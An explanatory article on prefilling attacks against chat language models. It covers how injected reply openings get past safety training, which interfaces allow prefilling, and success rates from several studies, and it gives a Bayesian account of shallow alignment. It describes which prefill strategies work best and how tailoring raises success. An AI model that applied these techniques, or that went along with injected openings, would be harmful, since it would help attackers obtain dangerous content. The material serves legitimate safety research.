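# Prefilling attacks on language models, and whether causal attention prevents a model from reconsidering injected text

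## How a chat model writes a reply, and what prefilling changes

A prefilling attack is a way to get a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, usually an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. Most chat models write from left to right and never revise earlier words. They also use causal attention, so each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. How a model produces text determines whether it has to go along with an opening it did not write or can still refuse.

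### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split into more pieces. For example, in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12 German words of an Einstein paper's title. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 128,000 entries for DeepSeek-3.2 and 262,144 for Gemma-3.

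Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds that to the text and runs the model again, and now "the" has the highest probability, at 0.77. The software repeats this one token at a time until the reply ends, and a model that writes this way is called autoregressive.

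The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Writing x for the text the model starts from and y(1), y(2) and so on for the tokens it adds:

P(y(1..n) | x) = P(y(1) | x) × P(y(2) | x, y(1)) × … × P(y(n) | x, y(1..n−1))

The bar means "given". So the chance that the model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, and no step in the loop changes an earlier token. In *Can You Detect the Difference?*, Tarım and Onan (2025) describe this as the main contrast with diffusion models, which can revise a word after placing it.

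The loop also works the same way regardless of how a token got into the text. If the model had drawn "your", it would have continued from "So long and thanks for your". If a person had typed "your" at the same spot, which is what prefilling does, the model would have continued from the same text with the same probabilities for the next word.

### A conversation as one long text

A chat window shows separate messages from a user and an assistant, but the underlying model still only continues a text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software for running language models, says, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens".

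A chat template turns a list of messages into such a sequence. It joins the messages and puts special tokens around each one to show where a turn begins and whose turn it is. If a user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, the model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The text ends there, and the most likely continuation is an answer, because developers have trained the model on many conversations in the same format. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves off the last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

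Each developer chooses its own markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model (a model trained only to predict text, before any chat training), but their templates mark the user's turn differently, and each would perform much worse with the other's template. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that the same logical role corresponds to entirely different token sequences in different model families.

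The markers are numbered entries in the vocabulary and appear in the same sequence as the rest of the text. *Breaking the Block* (2025) gives the numbers for two model families. In the Llama series, the word "assistant" is entry 78191 and the markers on either side of it are 128006 and 128007. In the Qwen series, the word is entry 77091 and the marker that opens a turn is 151644. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which OpenAI made by adding tokens for the chat format to an existing vocabulary.

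### Why a refusal usually comes first

Developers train chat models further to make them more likely to refuse harmful requests, generally using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes its own replies, which are scored based on human preferences, and learns to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones.

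Safety training also pushes the refusal to the very start of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. People who write example replies do not naturally write one that starts to help and then refuses. And once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scoring has almost none to penalise. As a result, the openings vary little. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma chat model of similar size began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

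Later models have the same habit. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) examined the safe replies of three of them to 2,000 harmful prompts and counted how often each five-token opening appeared. The ten most common openings from Llama-3.1 all begin with "I can't" and together account for 1,119 replies. Qwen's refusals mostly start with an apology. Mistral's openings vary more, and its most common one, "It's important to note that", could lead to either a refusal or an answer.

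After a harmful request, most of the probability for the next token is on a few words that begin a refusal. The model samples one of them and continues the refusal from there.

### Prefilling defined

Prefilling takes the first draws away from the model. Let x be everything up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In ordinary use the model draws its first token from

P(y(1) | x)

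and continues from there. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define a prefill as a fixed sequence of k tokens, written ŷ(1..k), that someone places at the start of the reply. The model skips its first k draws, and its first real choice is token k+1, which it draws from

P(y(k+1) | x, ŷ(1..k))

The hat marks tokens that the model did not choose. A prefill meant to get past a refusal is called an injected prefix, and using one is a prefilling attack. Struppek and colleagues found these attacks effective against every major family of openly downloadable models.

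Prefilling changes only the text to the right of the bar. The request, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the function P stay the same. A model will compute next-token probabilities given any text, including text it would almost never write itself. By the product rule above, the probability that a safety-trained model opens its reply to a harmful request with a cheerful agreement is P(ŷ(1..k) | x), which is tiny if training has worked. Prefilling doesn't raise this probability, but makes it irrelevant because the tokens are already in place.

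When the model has written the first k tokens of a reply itself, it draws token k+1 from P(y(k+1) | x, y(1..k)). The second formula differs only in the hat, which is notation for human readers, while the model receives only token numbers. The template marks whose turn it is but not who wrote the words in that turn, so an injected prefix follows the assistant's marker just as the model's own words would.

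The text itself can still hold clues about who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely chat models spread their next-token probabilities, and found that they continue their own writing with more confidence than other models' replies to the same prompts. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The researchers inserted words into a model's turn that contradicted its settled preference on a harmless question, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, and then asked whether the words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. In a separate test on longer conversations,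 where the instruction was only to continue, models almost never brought up whether the text was theirs. So a model can sometimes guess who wrote the text from its style or content, but the format gives it no firmer evidence.

### A brace, and the ordinary uses of prefilling

Most prefills have nothing to do with attacks. Anthropic, Claude's developer, long taught its customers to use them. Its standard example asks Claude to extract product details from a short description and return them as JSON, a plain-text data format in which a record begins with an opening brace. Without a prefill, Claude tended to add conversational text around the data and end with an offer of further help, which would cause a program that expects only JSON to fail.

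Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* solves this by opening the reply with `{`. Counting the brace as one token, k is 1 and ŷ(1) is the brace. With the first token fixed, the model cannot start with "Here is the information you asked for". It draws its second token from P(y(2) | x, {), and after a request for JSON and an opening brace, almost the only plausible continuation is a quotation mark and a field name. In the example, Claude continued with the name "SmartHome Mini", the size, the price and the two colours, then closed the brace. The returned text does not include the opening brace, so the developer's program has to add it back before reading the result.

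Jurafsky and Martin use prefilling for classification. Their prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative and offers the choices (P) and (N). The assistant's answer then opens with "I believe the best answer is: (", which leaves P and N as the only sensible continuations.

Prefilling is simple to implement. A template normally closes each message with an end marker. To prefill, Hugging Face's library strips the marker from the last assistant message so that the model continues it. One of the library's tools does this by default whenever the last message belongs to the assistant. With reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, a developer can prefill either the working or the answer. The model can continue a prefilled working, but if the prefill goes into the answer, the template closes the working first and the model cannot add to it.

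According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, customers used prefills to force a format, skip introductory phrases, resume interrupted replies, and add reminders to long conversations. They also used prefills "to steer around unnecessary refusals", which is the same operation as the attack, applied to requests that the model should have answered. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests that end in a partial assistant message, and the company directs developers who need JSON to a feature that constrains replies to a given structure. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can still use prefills.

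Researchers and evaluators also use prefills to put a model into situations it would seldom reach on its own. Wang and colleagues describe evaluations that place a model partway through serious misbehaviour, with the earlier steps already in its own turns, to see whether it continues. Prefilling is also used in AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of an untrusted model, where a protocol may edit or replace what the model has written before letting it continue.

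Qi and colleagues reversed the attack by using a prefill to make models refuse. They gave the 330 harmful instructions to base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. The Llama model produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the Gemma model 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, without changing their weights, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

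## Prefilling as an attack: who can use it and how often it works

Inserting an apology at the start of a base model's reply can make it refuse. An attacker can use the same method to make a safety-trained model help with a harmful request, by inserting an agreement instead. Published success rates for this attack range from under 1% to almost 100%. Some of that variation reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers word the prefill, how many times they try and what they count as a success. The attacker must be able to write in the model's turn, which most people who use chatbots cannot do.

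### Neighbouring attacks

Other attacks also try to get past the refusal at the start of a reply and are easy to confuse with prefilling. They differ from prefilling in who picks the reply's first token, or in what the model computes when it picks that token.

The simplest way to get a chosen opening is to ask for it. A user adds a sentence such as "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here is'" to the request. That sentence becomes part of x, the text the model starts from, but the model still draws y(1) itself, so it can draw "I" and continue with "cannot". Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo with two sets of harmful instructions. It worked 3% or 4% of the time. They attributed the failure to safety training, which teaches models not to follow prompts they detect as harmful.

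An optimised suffix also sits in the user's turn. The attacker's software searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes an affirmative opening likely when added after the request, so it changes x to raise P(ŷ(1..k) | x). Prefilling is much faster because it needs no search. For 100 instructions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wang, Chen and colleagues needed 56,293 seconds, or nearly 16 hours, with the suffix search known as GCG, and 393 seconds with prefilling. The suffixes also worked less often than prefilling, with a success rate of 6%.

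A forged earlier turn is closer to prefilling. Anyone who uses a model through a programming interface sends the whole conversation history, and can invent the assistant's earlier turns. For example, a sender might forge an exchange in which the assistant promised to answer only in rhyme, and then ask about the weather. The forged promise ends with its own end marker and a new user turn follows, so the model still generates the first token of its reply, but with the forged promise in its context. Attackers can also combine the two methods. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested 14 variants of prefilling in 2026, and most of the successes came from variants that added a forged earlier agreement to the prefill.

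Abliteration changes the function P itself by editing a model's weights so that it seldom refuses anything, and people share models edited this way. Struppek and colleagues sent harmful requests to edited versions of three models, five times each and with no prefill. The edited GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, helped with 98.3% of the requests. Edited versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next helped with 91.6% for Instruct and 78.2% for Thinking, a reasoning model. Prefilling the original models worked about as often when the attacker could try every kind of prefill. When GPT-5.2 judged the quality of the replies, the prefilled ones won 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS, but the edited models won 85.8% and 92.2% for the two Qwen models.

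Anyone who holds a model's weights can therefore prefill its responses or edit the weights, so resistance to every prefill would not stop a determined attacker who has them. Such resistance would still remove the easiest method of attack, and it would matter more where the attacker reaches the original model through someone else's interface.

Prefilling attacks are about as old as open chat models. According to Struppek and colleagues, Vega and colleagues first showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models, and the method also became known as a priming attack. In 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues combined prefilling with an automatic search for a prompt suffix. In 2026 Dotsinski and Eustratiadis called the attack sockpuppetting. Do reports that their prefills, which were short statements of agreement, succeeded up to 77% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and about 95%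 on a Qwen model of similar size. Most of this work covered only a few models and kinds of prefill, so it could not show whether the weakness was general.

### Who can write the first tokens

Someone typing into a chat window controls only the user's turn, because the company's software opens the assistant's turn and starts the model. Developers who use the API send the list of messages themselves, and can prefill if the API accepts a list that ends with an unfinished assistant message. Anyone who runs open weights on their own hardware can prefill without permission.

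OpenAI does not offer prefilling in its interface. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on its developer forum, a poster whom Do identifies as an OpenAI engineer called the feature very useful but said there were no plans to allow it, because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Ted Sanders of OpenAI made the same point in a comment collected on the AI Alignment Forum under *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*. He also urged Anthropic to disable prefilling, and argued that each large provider that kept it made the others more likely to give in to customers and offer it.

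A response from Anthropic's side said that one reason for keeping prefilling was that the company thought its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to it. These are separate models that screen requests and replies. A screening model doesn't have to continue the reply, so an agreement at the start affects it less. Screening is a reasonable defence for a company that runs its own models, but it does little to protect open-weight models, because whoever runs them can leave it out.

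Anthropic withdrew the feature anyway. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the withdrawal to the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and give no reason. The change reached the company's small models later, with Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7. The notes for that release warn that code written for Haiku 4.5 could break, partly because a prefill can now return an error. So customers could apparently still prefill a current Claude model for eight months after the change to Opus.

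Rejecting a final assistant message does not stop a sender from forging earlier ones. Anthropic has a check that catches some of these forgeries, and on November 9, 2026, it extended the check to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. The interface returns an error if a developer's code changes an earlier message and then sends back one of the model's own reasoning blocks from a later turn. An invented history that contains no reasoning block does not trigger the check.

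Whether a model can be prefilled can depend on which company serves it. In Do's tests, Microsoft's Azure accepted prefills for GPT-4o, even though OpenAI's own interface does not allow them. Google's Vertex AI accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Amazon's Bedrock rejected them for Llama-3.1-8B, a model that anyone can download and prefill on their own computer. The common programs for serving open models, such as Ollama and vLLM, accept prefills unless an administrator adds a check.

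An attack can fail even when the interface accepts the prefill. Do attacked each model 420 times, sometimes to obtain malicious code and sometimes to make the model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 1.4% on GPT-4o and 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini. Every model that accepted a prefill failed at least twice. Do gives no figures for the same prompts without a prefill, so where failures were rare, it is hard to tell how many the prefill caused.

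DeepSeek's official interface accepted prefills in May 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request but complied with 99.6% when the attack included a prefill. Removing prefill support would not have protected it, because two attacks that used no prefill reached 99.6% and 100%, and both took the researchers less time to prepare.

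### Fifty models and 23 kinds of prefill

The broadest evidence comes from a February 2026 study by Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They defined 23 prefill strategies and prepared five variants of each for every request, for a total of 115 attempts per request.

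Two other language models judged the replies. One scored how much a reply would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and the other classified the reply as harmful or not. An attempt counted as a success only if the score was at least 4 and the second judge classified the reply as harmful. The judges received the request and the target model's continuation, but not the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not count as harmful help.

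The researchers then summarised the attempts with two rates. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded. The best-strategy rate is the highest share achieved by a single strategy, counting a request as a success if at least one of that strategy's five variants worked. If strategy A succeeds on the first two of four requests, strategy B on the third and strategy C on the fourth, the any-strategy rate is 100% and the best-strategy rate is 50%.

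The any-strategy rate applies to an attacker who can keep trying and can recognise a good answer, which is a lot to assume of someone asking for expertise they lack. The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who needs much less persistence but already knows which strategy works best on that model. Both rates measure what a model's safeguards can withstand, rather than the chance that a single prefill works.

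Almost every model came close to 100% on the any-strategy rate. Among six large recent models, the lowest was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%. The best single strategy reached 74% on GLM-4.7 and more than 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS figure comes from prefilling the answer and leaving the model's reasoning empty.

With so many attempts, a model would sometimes give harmful help even without a prefill, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without one. In those runs, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help at least once for 83% of the requests, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points to its any-strategy rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently, and the prefill accounts for most of Kimi's result.

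Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Within most families the any-strategy rate hardly changed with size, and in one group of Qwen reasoning models the larger ones were more vulnerable. The researchers conclude that training matters more to safety than the number of parameters.

Success depended heavily on the wording of the prefill. A generic agreement such as "Sure, I can help you with that", the form most descriptions of the attack use, succeeded on an average of only 19.6% of requests across the six models. An agreement that named the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the strongest strategy, which was more elaborate, averaged 73.7%. Prefills that scrambled the text, such as by reversing it, were among the weakest. Recent models have evidently become better at resisting the plainest version of the attack, so testing only that version would make them look much safer than they are.

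### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have more opportunity to detect a problem before they answer, but the results for them are mixed. Struppek and colleagues put most of their prefills at the start of the reasoning. In successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, the harmful text usually appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers still counted these attacks as successes because the reasoning often contained organised, detailed instructions, and anyone running the model could read it.

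For GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, the any-strategy rate was 25% when the prefill went into its reasoning. The model typically explained briefly why it could not help and then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, the rate rose to at least 99%. Much of this model's resistance therefore seems to depend on reasoning before it answers.

Leaving out the reasoning also made the model less capable. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2%, and almost every strategy lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. Qwen3-Next, which kept its reasoning, lost little or nothing with most strategies. Struppek and colleagues point out that an attacker may not care, since many harmful requests require recalling facts rather than hard reasoning.

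Some of the resistance also disappeared when the researchers tailored the prefill to a specific model. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general strategy succeeded on 32.4% of requests and the tailored prefill on 54.8%. On GPT-OSS-120B, a tailored prefill in the reasoning reached 92.2%, compared with 25% for all the general strategies combined. Low success rates for general prefills are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from an attacker who has studied it.

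Later models are still vulnerable to prefilling. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 9, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its reply. They used the same short text for every request, so an opening can be highly effective without naming the request, even though naming it helped simple agreements in the earlier study. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the weights for download. At 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is too large for an ordinary computer, but a company or a well-funded group could run it.

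### The same words in the user's turn and the assistant's turn

None of these figures separates the effect of the words from the effect of their position. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to separate them by putting the same text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply. For a harmless request such as "How do I bake bread?", the text might be "There are some strategies to bake bread. A common approach is". The words stay in the same order, and only the marker between the two turns moves.

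On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the paper's headline comparison is a 2% success rate with the text in the user's turn against 69% with it in the assistant's turn. The 69% figure overstates the effect of position because, according to the paper's detailed results, it comes from a variant that also removes the harmful question from the user's turn. With the question left in place, moving the text to the assistant's turn raised the success rate from 2% to 48%.

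The effect did not carry over to GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the plain prefill succeeded only 2% of the time and the model often refused directly after the inserted words. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to a content filter around the model. OpenAI's policy on prefilling suggests that the interface may instead have treated the inserted text as a finished assistant message and opened a new turn after it. If so, the test used a forged earlier turn, and the model could start its reply with a refusal.

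The researchers also measured attention weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which set how much each position draws on every other. In the first of the model's 32 layers, the inserted text received about the same weight whether or not it was in the assistant's turn. In every later layer, it received more weight in the assistant's turn, up to about forty times as much. This fits the idea that the model processes its own side of the conversation differently, but it does not prove that the extra attention causes the compliance. Text in the assistant's turn is also slightly closer to the next token, which could account for part of the difference.

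### Why the rates differ

The studies do not measure the same thing, as a few of their results show side by side.

| Test | Attempts counted together | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chen and colleagues: plain prefill, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | No stock refusal phrase in the reply | 87% |
| The same replies | 1 | A trained classifier found that the model had complied | 48% |
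| Struppek and colleagues: generic agreement, average of six models | 5 | Two judges found substantial harmful help | 19.6% |
| Struppek and colleagues: all strategies, most models | 115 | Two judges found substantial harmful help | Near 100% |
| Do: 14 variants, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | Malicious code or leaked instructions | 15.7% |

Changing the definition of success can roughly halve the measured success rate. Many early tests searched each reply for phrases such as "I am sorry" and counted the attack as successful if they found none. But a reply can contain no refusal and still not help. After the prefill "There are some strategies to bake bread. A common approach is", for example, a model might write "to buy a loaf instead". On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Wang, Chen and colleagues found no refusal phrase in any of the replies to one set of 100 instructions, while the classifier counted only 53%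 as compliant. A phrase search can also count a reply as a refusal when it apologises and then helps.

The number of attempts has an equally large effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, an attack that works 3% of the time would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts and a 97% chance in 115 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because harder requests fail repeatedly, but trying more openings still helps in practice. On the two Llama 2 chat models, one opening succeeded on about half of the instructions, and four differently worded openings together succeeded on more than 90%. Do's 15.7% is a rate per attempt, so an attacker who can try all 14 variants could succeed on a much higher share of requests.

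The effect of a model's age is harder to isolate, because newer studies also tend to use stricter judges and different requests. Wang, Chen and colleagues compare an older and a newer model with everything else held fixed. Without an attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 8% of one set of instructions and the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct with none. With a prefill, the figures were 53% and 48% on that set, and 45% and 52% on another. Training had reduced compliance with direct requests but left compliance with prefilled ones about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released two years after Llama 3, shows the same pattern more strongly.

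## Why an affirmative opening makes refusal unlikely

Newer chat models refuse direct requests more reliably than older ones, but many still comply when an attacker inserts an agreement at the start of the reply. Both facts make sense if safety training mostly changes how a model opens its reply and that opening largely determines the rest.

### The conditioning argument

The usual explanation of prefilling attacks rests on three premises:

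1. Replies that open by agreeing mostly go on to help.
2. Language models learn this pattern from their training text, and safety training does not remove it.
3. A model continues from an injected prefix much as it would from its own words, so the prefix acts as evidence about which kind of reply is under way.

If these hold, then after an injected agreement the model assigns most of the probability to tokens that continue a compliant response. In Struppek and colleagues' explanation of the attack, the agreement creates a context that implies compliance, which makes refusal tokens less likely.

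In everyday text, agreement is usually followed by help. After "Sure, here is a recipe for bread:", a reader expects ingredients, and a refusal would look like a mistake. Models learn this pattern before any safety training. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful reply, and ran them through the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each position, they recorded the probability of the reply's actual next token. For both refusals and harmful replies, this probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible. Lyu and colleagues call this tendency autoregressive consistency. Once a reply has started in one direction, the model becomes increasingly likely to continue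 in it.

The premise about injected text is less obvious but plausible, because nothing in the chat format marks who wrote the words in the assistant's turn. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a simple, readable piece of text gets past safety training far more often when it is placed at the start of the reply than in the prompt.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a safety-trained model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. A complying reply opens with the attacker's chosen agreement with probability 0.3, and a refusing reply does so with probability 0.00001. These numbers are illustrative.

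Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reply with this opening is a refusing one:

P(refusing | prefix) = P(prefix | refusing) × P(refusing) / P(prefix)

= (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01)

≈ 0.0033

For example, out of 10 million replies, 9.9 million are refusals, and 99 of those open with the agreement. The other 100,000 are compliant, and 30,000 of those open with it. Only 99 of the 30,099 replies with this opening, or about 0.3%, are refusals. A model that refuses 99% of the time when it writes its own opening would therefore almost never refuse after this one.

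The opening is 30,000 times as common among complying replies as among refusing ones, so it shifts the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of refusal to about 300 to 1 in favour of compliance. Any opening more than 99 times as common among complying replies would be enough to make compliance more likely than refusal.

The figure of 0.3 is about right for a common first word but high for a whole phrase. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that the most likely first token on harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of 0.26, while refusals typically began with "I". If only 0.3% of complying replies used the exact phrase, and the figure for refusing replies stayed the same, the chance of refusal after the prefix would be about 25%. In practice a longer phrase would also be rarer among refusing replies, so the ratio between the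 two figures matters more than either one alone.

Each token of the prefix multiplies the odds of compliance by the token's probability in a complying reply divided by its probability in a refusing one, given the tokens before it. "Sure" might already favour compliance, and "here is" would favour it further. Struppek and colleagues found that an agreement worked much better when it named the request, which fits this account. A polite "I can help you with that" could still lead into a safe alternative, but a refusing reply would seldom announce the content it was about to withhold.

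The example also suggests why more refusal training of the ordinary kind might not help. Suppose further training cuts complying replies from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of refusal after the prefix rises from 0.3% to 25%. But this training also makes refusals more uniform. If only 1 in 10 million refusing replies now opens with the agreement, the chance of refusal falls back to 0.3%, even though the model complies with direct requests a hundred times less often.

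Researchers used this kind of arithmetic before prefilling attracted much attention. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) writes a model's output as a weighted mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved components, and proves that a prompt can change the weights. *PICLe* (2024) uses a similar formula in which the prompt affects the weight on each "persona". In both papers, the text so far shifts the balance among kinds of behaviour the model can already produce. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly describes safety training as raising the probability of refusal patterns the model already had while leaving its harmful capabilities in place.

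### Replies that agree and then turn back

If a model can only comply or refuse, a reply that opens by agreeing almost always complies. But a model could also write a third kind of reply, which agrees and then withdraws the agreement: "Sure, I can help with that. However, on reflection I shouldn't." Suppose these replies use the attacker's opening with probability 0.3, the same as complying replies, and their share of the prior comes from the refusing replies, so the prior for complying replies stays at 0.01.

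| Prior probability of agreeing and then turning back | Chance that the reply ends in refusal, given the prefix |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.0001 | 1.3% |
| 0.001 | 9.4% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% |

All five imaginary models decline 99% of direct requests, so a test without prefills would not distinguish them. Their refusal rates differ enormously once an attacker writes the opening. The prefix nearly eliminates replies that refuse from the start, but it doesn't separate replies that later refuse from replies that comply, because both begin the same way. The refusal rate after the prefix therefore depends on how common later refusals are relative to compliance.

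An experiment gives this idea some support. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, put example conversations before a harmful request and then prefilled the first six tokens of the reply. In some runs, the assistant in the examples refused outright, and in others it agreed and then refused after a word such as "however". In the terms of the table, the outright refusals should add weight mainly to replies that the prefix has already ruled out, while the "however" examples should add weight mainly to replies that are still possible.

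The results on Vicuna-13B followed that pattern almost exactly. A classifier judged 91.3% of attacks on the AdvBench set successful without examples, 86.0% with examples of plain refusals, and 6.3% with the "however" examples. Results on other models fit the pattern less closely. Plain refusals cut Falcon-7B's attack success rate from 86.7% to 28.3%, though the "however" examples cut it further, to 1.2%. On Mistral-7B, the "however" examples lowered the rate only from 95.4% to 84.8%, or to 63.1% when their wording varied. On another set of requests, SorryBench, the "however" examples lowered Vicuna-13B's rate only from 64.4% to 53.6%. So examples of turning back can make models do it much more often, but the effect is not reliable.

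They also made most of the models refuse more harmless requests. Xue and colleagues think models rarely refuse after an affirmative opening because pretraining text has too few sentences that take back an agreement. This is plausible, since few people agree to something and retract it in the next sentence. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on replies that begin to comply and then refuse can also teach models to do this.

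### The shallow-alignment diagnosis

The worked example assumes that safety training changes how often a model starts to comply but has little effect on what it does after that. Qi and colleagues gathered the first systematic evidence for this in 2024. They called it shallow safety alignment, meaning that training changes the model's probabilities mostly in the first few tokens of a reply.

They began from a shortcut that the product rule leaves open. Write h for a harmful reply and h(1) for its first token. Then

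P(h | x) = P(h(1) | x) × P(rest of h | x, h(1))

Training can bring the probability of the whole harmful reply to zero by bringing only P(h(1) | x), the probability of its first token, to zero. The second factor, the probability of the rest of the reply given that token, can stay as high as 1. In that extreme case, the model would never begin the harmful reply itself but would be certain to finish it if someone else supplied the first token.

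To see how close real models come to the extreme case, Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the base models underneath them. They took 330 harmful instructions and obtained a harmful answer to each from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Then they went through each answer token by token, giving both models of a pair the same text and comparing their probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

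D = Σ A(v) × log(A(v) / B(v))

Here A(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, B(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the two models assign identical probabilities, D is zero. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, and the chat model gave them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 while the base model gave them 0.5 each, D would be about 0.64 (using natural logarithms).

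The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. A little way into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training. This agreement helps an attacker whatever its cause. Some of it would arise between any two language models, because they will agree wherever the next word is obvious, and Lyu and colleagues' measurements show that words become easier to predict as a reply goes on.

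A base model also looks safe if its response is prefilled with a refusal. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the Llama and Gemma base models gave harmful answers about 2% and 1% of the time, respectively, compared with about 14% for both after just "I apologize". Since the base models could already continue a refusal, safety training needed to add little beyond the first words.

Qi and colleagues then measured how the success of the attack depends on the length of the prefix. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first k tokens of each harmful answer and let it continue. The success rate was near zero with no prefill and rose quickly:

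| Tokens prefilled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the increase in the attack's success rate came from the first five tokens, and the last 20 added less than one percentage point. Under the simple version of the Bayes example, the rate should have kept climbing towards 100% as the evidence for compliance accumulated. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success, so the remaining 43% could include weak or partly harmful answers as well as refusals. If many were refusals, this model refused after an affirmative opening far more often than the two-kind example allows.

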